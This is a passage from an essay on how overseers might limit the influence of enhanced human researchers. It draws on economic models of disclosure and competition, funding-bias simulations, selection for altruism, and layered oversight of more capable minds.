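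*Designing Incentives for Heterogeneous Researchers* (Yoder, 2022) proves that an overseer who can't specify the design of an investigation can do just as well by paying for the strength of the evidence as by paying for a particular kind of investigation. For instance, a lawyer may stop investigating after finding one damning document, so the client never learns what she would have done otherwise, but the client can still pay according to how strong the evidence is. The proof assumes that researchers can't hide results, differ only in how hard they find the work, and don't care which answer comes out. Paying for strong evidence could lead such researchers to choose a good study, but a prosecutor who wants convictions would need a payment large enough to outweigh that wish.

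Registration also has drawbacks. Some of the unplanned improvements in the 12 heart trials may be real discoveries, but a strict overseer would have to treat them as hints to test in another trial. A plan fixed in advance could be nearly useless for mostly exploratory research.

### What if researchers want opposite things?

Courts let the defence answer the prosecution rather than relying on prosecutors to design fair investigations. In 1986, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts gave an economic argument that this protects even a naive overseer.

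Suppose two researchers both know a flood barrier's rating, from 1 to 5, and either can prove it. One wants the barrier built and the other wants it stopped. The city doesn't know about unravelling, and treats any barrier it has heard nothing about as a 3. The first researcher will prove every 4 and 5, and the second every 1 and 2. Only the 3s stay hidden, and the city already values those correctly, so it gets every rating right without having to be suspicious of either researcher.

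Opposition also helps with the choice of study. Suppose the defence can order further tests on the prosecutor's 60 "guilty" defendants, each of whom is exactly 50% likely to be guilty. It could choose a test that identifies just one or two of the guilty and leaves everyone else slightly under 50%, so the judge would acquit nearly all of them. The prosecutor would then order another test, and so on. As long as anyone's guilt remains uncertain, one side gains by testing further, so the testing can stop only when the judge knows whether each defendant is guilty.

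This depends on both sides being able to add any test they like to what the other has revealed. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that competition can increase or decrease how much is revealed. It also identifies which conditions on the available tests ensure that competing researchers never reveal less than they would if they colluded, whatever their goals. If the prosecutor's test used up the only blood sample, the defence couldn't respond with its own test, and the guarantee could fail.

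Adding more rivals can help further. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each researcher promotes their own proposal and the overseer picks one. Each reveals more as the number of rivals grows, and with infinitely many they reveal everything. Wu and Ye's laboratory experiment, *Competition in Persuasion*, offers some support. It found that two competing persuaders who spoke in turn revealed more in total than a single one.

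### How a second researcher can make things worse

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found an important exception when researchers must spend time or resources to disclose what they know, for example months writing a proof that outsiders can check.

Suppose half of all barriers are sound. Alice always knows which, and earns £1,000 for every percentage point of confidence the city has in her barrier. Proving that a barrier is sound costs her £45,000.

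1. If Alice is the only researcher and says nothing about a sound barrier, the city is at most 50% confident in it. A proof raises this to 100%, so she gains at least £50,000 and pays for the proof. The city learns the truth about every barrier.
2. Now the city hires Ben, who also wants barriers built. He can prove 60% of the sound ones at almost no cost, and Alice can't tell in advance which.
3. Alice's proof now matters only in the 40% of cases where Ben has none. It gains her at most 40% of £100,000, or £40,000, so she stops writing proofs.
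4. Out of 100 barriers, 50 are sound. Ben proves 30 of them. The city can't tell the other 20 from the 50 unsound ones.

The city knows less even though it has twice as many researchers. Kartik and colleagues show that this can happen even if the two researchers want opposite things. The general reason is that each researcher expects the other's evidence to move the overseer towards what they privately believe, so paying to reveal that belief seems less worthwhile.

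The effect reverses if hiding results costs money. A researcher with bad news expects the other's evidence to reveal it anyway, so they have less reason to pay to conceal it. Each researcher therefore discloses more than they would alone, and the overseer always gains from an additional researcher. Kartik and colleagues give the example of the $70 million fine that the US road safety regulator imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report deaths and injuries. If neither hiding nor disclosing results costs money, each researcher discloses exactly what they would have disclosed alone, and the overseer benefits from the second report.

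These results assume that the researchers' evidence is independent and that they care about the overseer's confidence in a simple, proportional way. It still seems right that an overseer who brings in rivals should also punish concealment, which the European regulators have so far been slow to do. Disclosure would be even more burdensome for enhanced researchers, because explaining a result to much slower people may take longer than finding it.

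### Separate teams as a yardstick

Rivals can also discourage low effort, even if they have no quarrel with each other. Suppose Boris and Clara have each found both a one-year and a three-year water filter. Each values having their own one-year filter accepted at 10 and their own three-year filter at 6. The overseer accepts whichever filter lasts longer and tosses a coin if they're equal. If both submit the one-year filter, each gets 5 on average. Either could get 6 by submitting the three-year filter instead, so both will end up submitting it.

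If the three-year filter were worth only 4 to each team, neither team would want to switch to it. Adding a third team would fix this, because each team would then win with the one-year filter only a third of the time and get an average of 3.33, which is less than 4. The more the researchers dislike what the overseer wants, the more teams the overseer needs, and each team spends its time repeating the others' work.

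Boris and Clara would each get 5 if they agreed on the one-year filter and 3 if they competed honestly, so both would prefer to agree. In a single contest each is tempted to break the agreement, but over many contests they could sustain it by punishing whoever does. The students Cardella and Depew studied held back as a group only when they could talk to each other, which suggests keeping the teams apart. That would be hard in a small community of enhanced people, who might well prefer one another's company and be able to predict one another's choices without talking.

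Competition doesn't reduce the influence if the researchers want the same outcome and care about it more than the credit. If Boris and Clara both want the world to use one-year filters, neither minds whose design the overseer accepts. Gentzkow and Kamenica's result doesn't help here, because it guarantees only that competitors will reveal at least as much as colluders. Researchers who were raised and enhanced together may have similar values, in which case five teams would protect the overseer from steering no better than one.

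An overseer could try to create opposition by paying one team to find fault with another's work. This should help most with wording, because a critic can easily restate "200 saved" as "400 dead". It helps less with problems the other team left out, because a critic can point these out only if the overseer already considers questions nobody has answered. A paid critic who privately agrees with the other team can also hold back criticism.

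### Can independent money correct a biased field?

Holman and Bruner used their model to test whether a public agency could restore the balance when a company biases a field by funding scientists whose methods happen to suit it, and found that the obvious policy made things worse.

But agencies like to fund productive scientists, and the company's money has made the scientists it favours productive. To extend the earlier simplified example, suppose every laboratory publishes ten studies a year. The company pays for 20 more at each laboratory whose method makes its drug look good. A public agency can then pay for 20 more at each laboratory it supports.

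| Public funding | Studies per laboratory, favourable to unfavourable method | Share of the field using the favourable method after three generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 to 10 | 96% |
| For the most productive laboratories | 50 to 10 | 99% |
| For all laboratories that do well without company money | 50 to 30 | 82% |

The field starts at 50% in each case. In the last row, the agency ignores work that the company paid for, so all the laboratories qualify equally. Holman and Bruner found that a policy of this kind significantly improved their simulated community. In my example, it only slows the bias, because the company is still paying.

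The heart-drug disaster followed the same pattern. Roger Winkle was an early enthusiast for judging drugs by whether they suppressed irregular heartbeats, and companies funded him. When he found a potentially deadly side effect and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who kept to the favourable method stayed productive, and many also received grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

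Agencies could also hand out money at random. In the 2023 version of the model, a funder who chose at random effectively counteracted the bias. Like the lottery for problems, random funding wastes some money on weaker scientists. Ignoring company-funded work has a similar drawback, because an agency would discard real evidence of ability. Scientists would probably also object.

Company money doesn't always lead to favourable results. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of Kaplan and Irvin's 25 later heart trials, and all but two of those found no significant effect. A public institute was in charge of these trials, and the researchers had to name their main outcome. This is weak evidence, from one kind of trial, that strict rules can matter more than where the money comes from.

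When researchers are enhanced, the people who assess grants also have to be independent. If only enhanced researchers can judge a proposal, a public agency will need them on its panels, and its funding will be independent of the companies but not of the researchers.

### Choosing the people

All these measures would matter less if the researchers wanted what the overseers want. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on this.

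Selecting candidates for altruism can improve the odds a good deal without making a whole team safe. Suppose 80% of candidates are altruistic and an assessment is right about 90% of the time for altruists and non-altruists alike. Of 100 candidates, 72 altruists and two others pass, so 97% of those chosen are altruistic. But in a team of 20, there is still a 42% chance that at least one isn't. If half of the non-altruists act well enough to pass, that chance rises to 93%.

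How much this matters depends on how many people see each result. One bad member who works alone can withhold whatever he finds. If three people see every result, all three would have to keep quiet, which would be very rare if 97% of members were altruists and their failings were unrelated. This may be the best use of selection, because an overseer who can't follow the work needs only one honest insider who can, like Donald Roy in the machine shop. But colleagues may press an insider to keep quiet, much as the Hawthorne wiremen pressed one another to slow down.

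Selection does not protect against honest mistakes that researchers share, and might make them more likely if the assessors choose people who resemble each other. Overseers who trust the team may also stop paying for registration and rivals, which would have caught some of what the assessors missed.

### Overseers who are enhanced as well

Going slowly would let people examine each small increase in ability before allowing the next. It would also produce moderately enhanced people who could oversee the more enhanced ones. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a layered scheme of this kind for human brains emulated in software. Less capable minds keep authority over more capable ones, but each layer supervises only minds slightly more capable than itself. Developers first try a new enhancement on a few copies, and less enhanced minds check those copies for unwelcome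 changes before anyone extends the enhancement to others.

An enhanced mind that runs as software can be copied, which allows tests that can't be done on a biological brain. Supervisors could compare the mind with a copy saved before the change, or give the same problem to two copies and tell only one what the answer is for. If the informed copy kept failing where the other succeeded, that would be the kind of evidence of deliberate low effort that is hard to get from people. These tests would also raise serious questions about how anyone may treat such minds, and Benson-Tilsen considers emulation the method most likely to distort a person's values.

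Building the layers with living people would be slow. If each layer were one standard deviation above the last and germline engineering took 20 years per layer, reaching Benson-Tilsen's goal of seven standard deviations would take 140 years. Institutions could raise several layers at once, but then nobody would have examined one layer before creating the next. Enhancing adults would be faster, and although it might add only two or three standard deviations, that could be enough to make them useful overseers.

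A longer chain is also more likely to fail. If each layer has a 95% chance of judging the next correctly, and one mistake is enough to ruin the scheme, seven layers succeed about 70% of the time. At 99% per layer, they succeed about 93% of the time. Using fewer layers widens the gap between them, and nobody knows how wide a gap people can manage. The middle layers may also come to feel closer to the people above them than to the ordinary people below. Even so, a moderately enhanced overseer could help with every form of influence, because the main difficulty is that overseers can't tell what else the researcher could have done.

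The table gives a rough judgement of how much each measure would limit each form of influence if overseers enforced it properly.

| Measure | Problem selection | Choice of investigation | Selective disclosure | Order and wording | Selective effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers set the problems | A lot, for questions people can already state | Little | None | None | May make it worse |
| Lots drawn from an approved list | A lot, if researchers can't shape the list | None | None | None | May make it worse |
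| Registration and compulsory reporting | None | Little | A lot, for studies that are hard to hide | Some | None |
| Rivals with opposed aims | Some | A lot, if each can add tests | A lot, if hiding is costly and disclosure cheap | A lot | Some |
| Separate teams on one problem | Little | Little | Some | Little | A lot, unless they share aims or collude |
| Independent funding that ignores sponsored work | Some | Some | None | None | None |
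| Selection for altruism | Some | Some | A lot, if several people see each result | Some | Some |
| Moderately enhanced overseers | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
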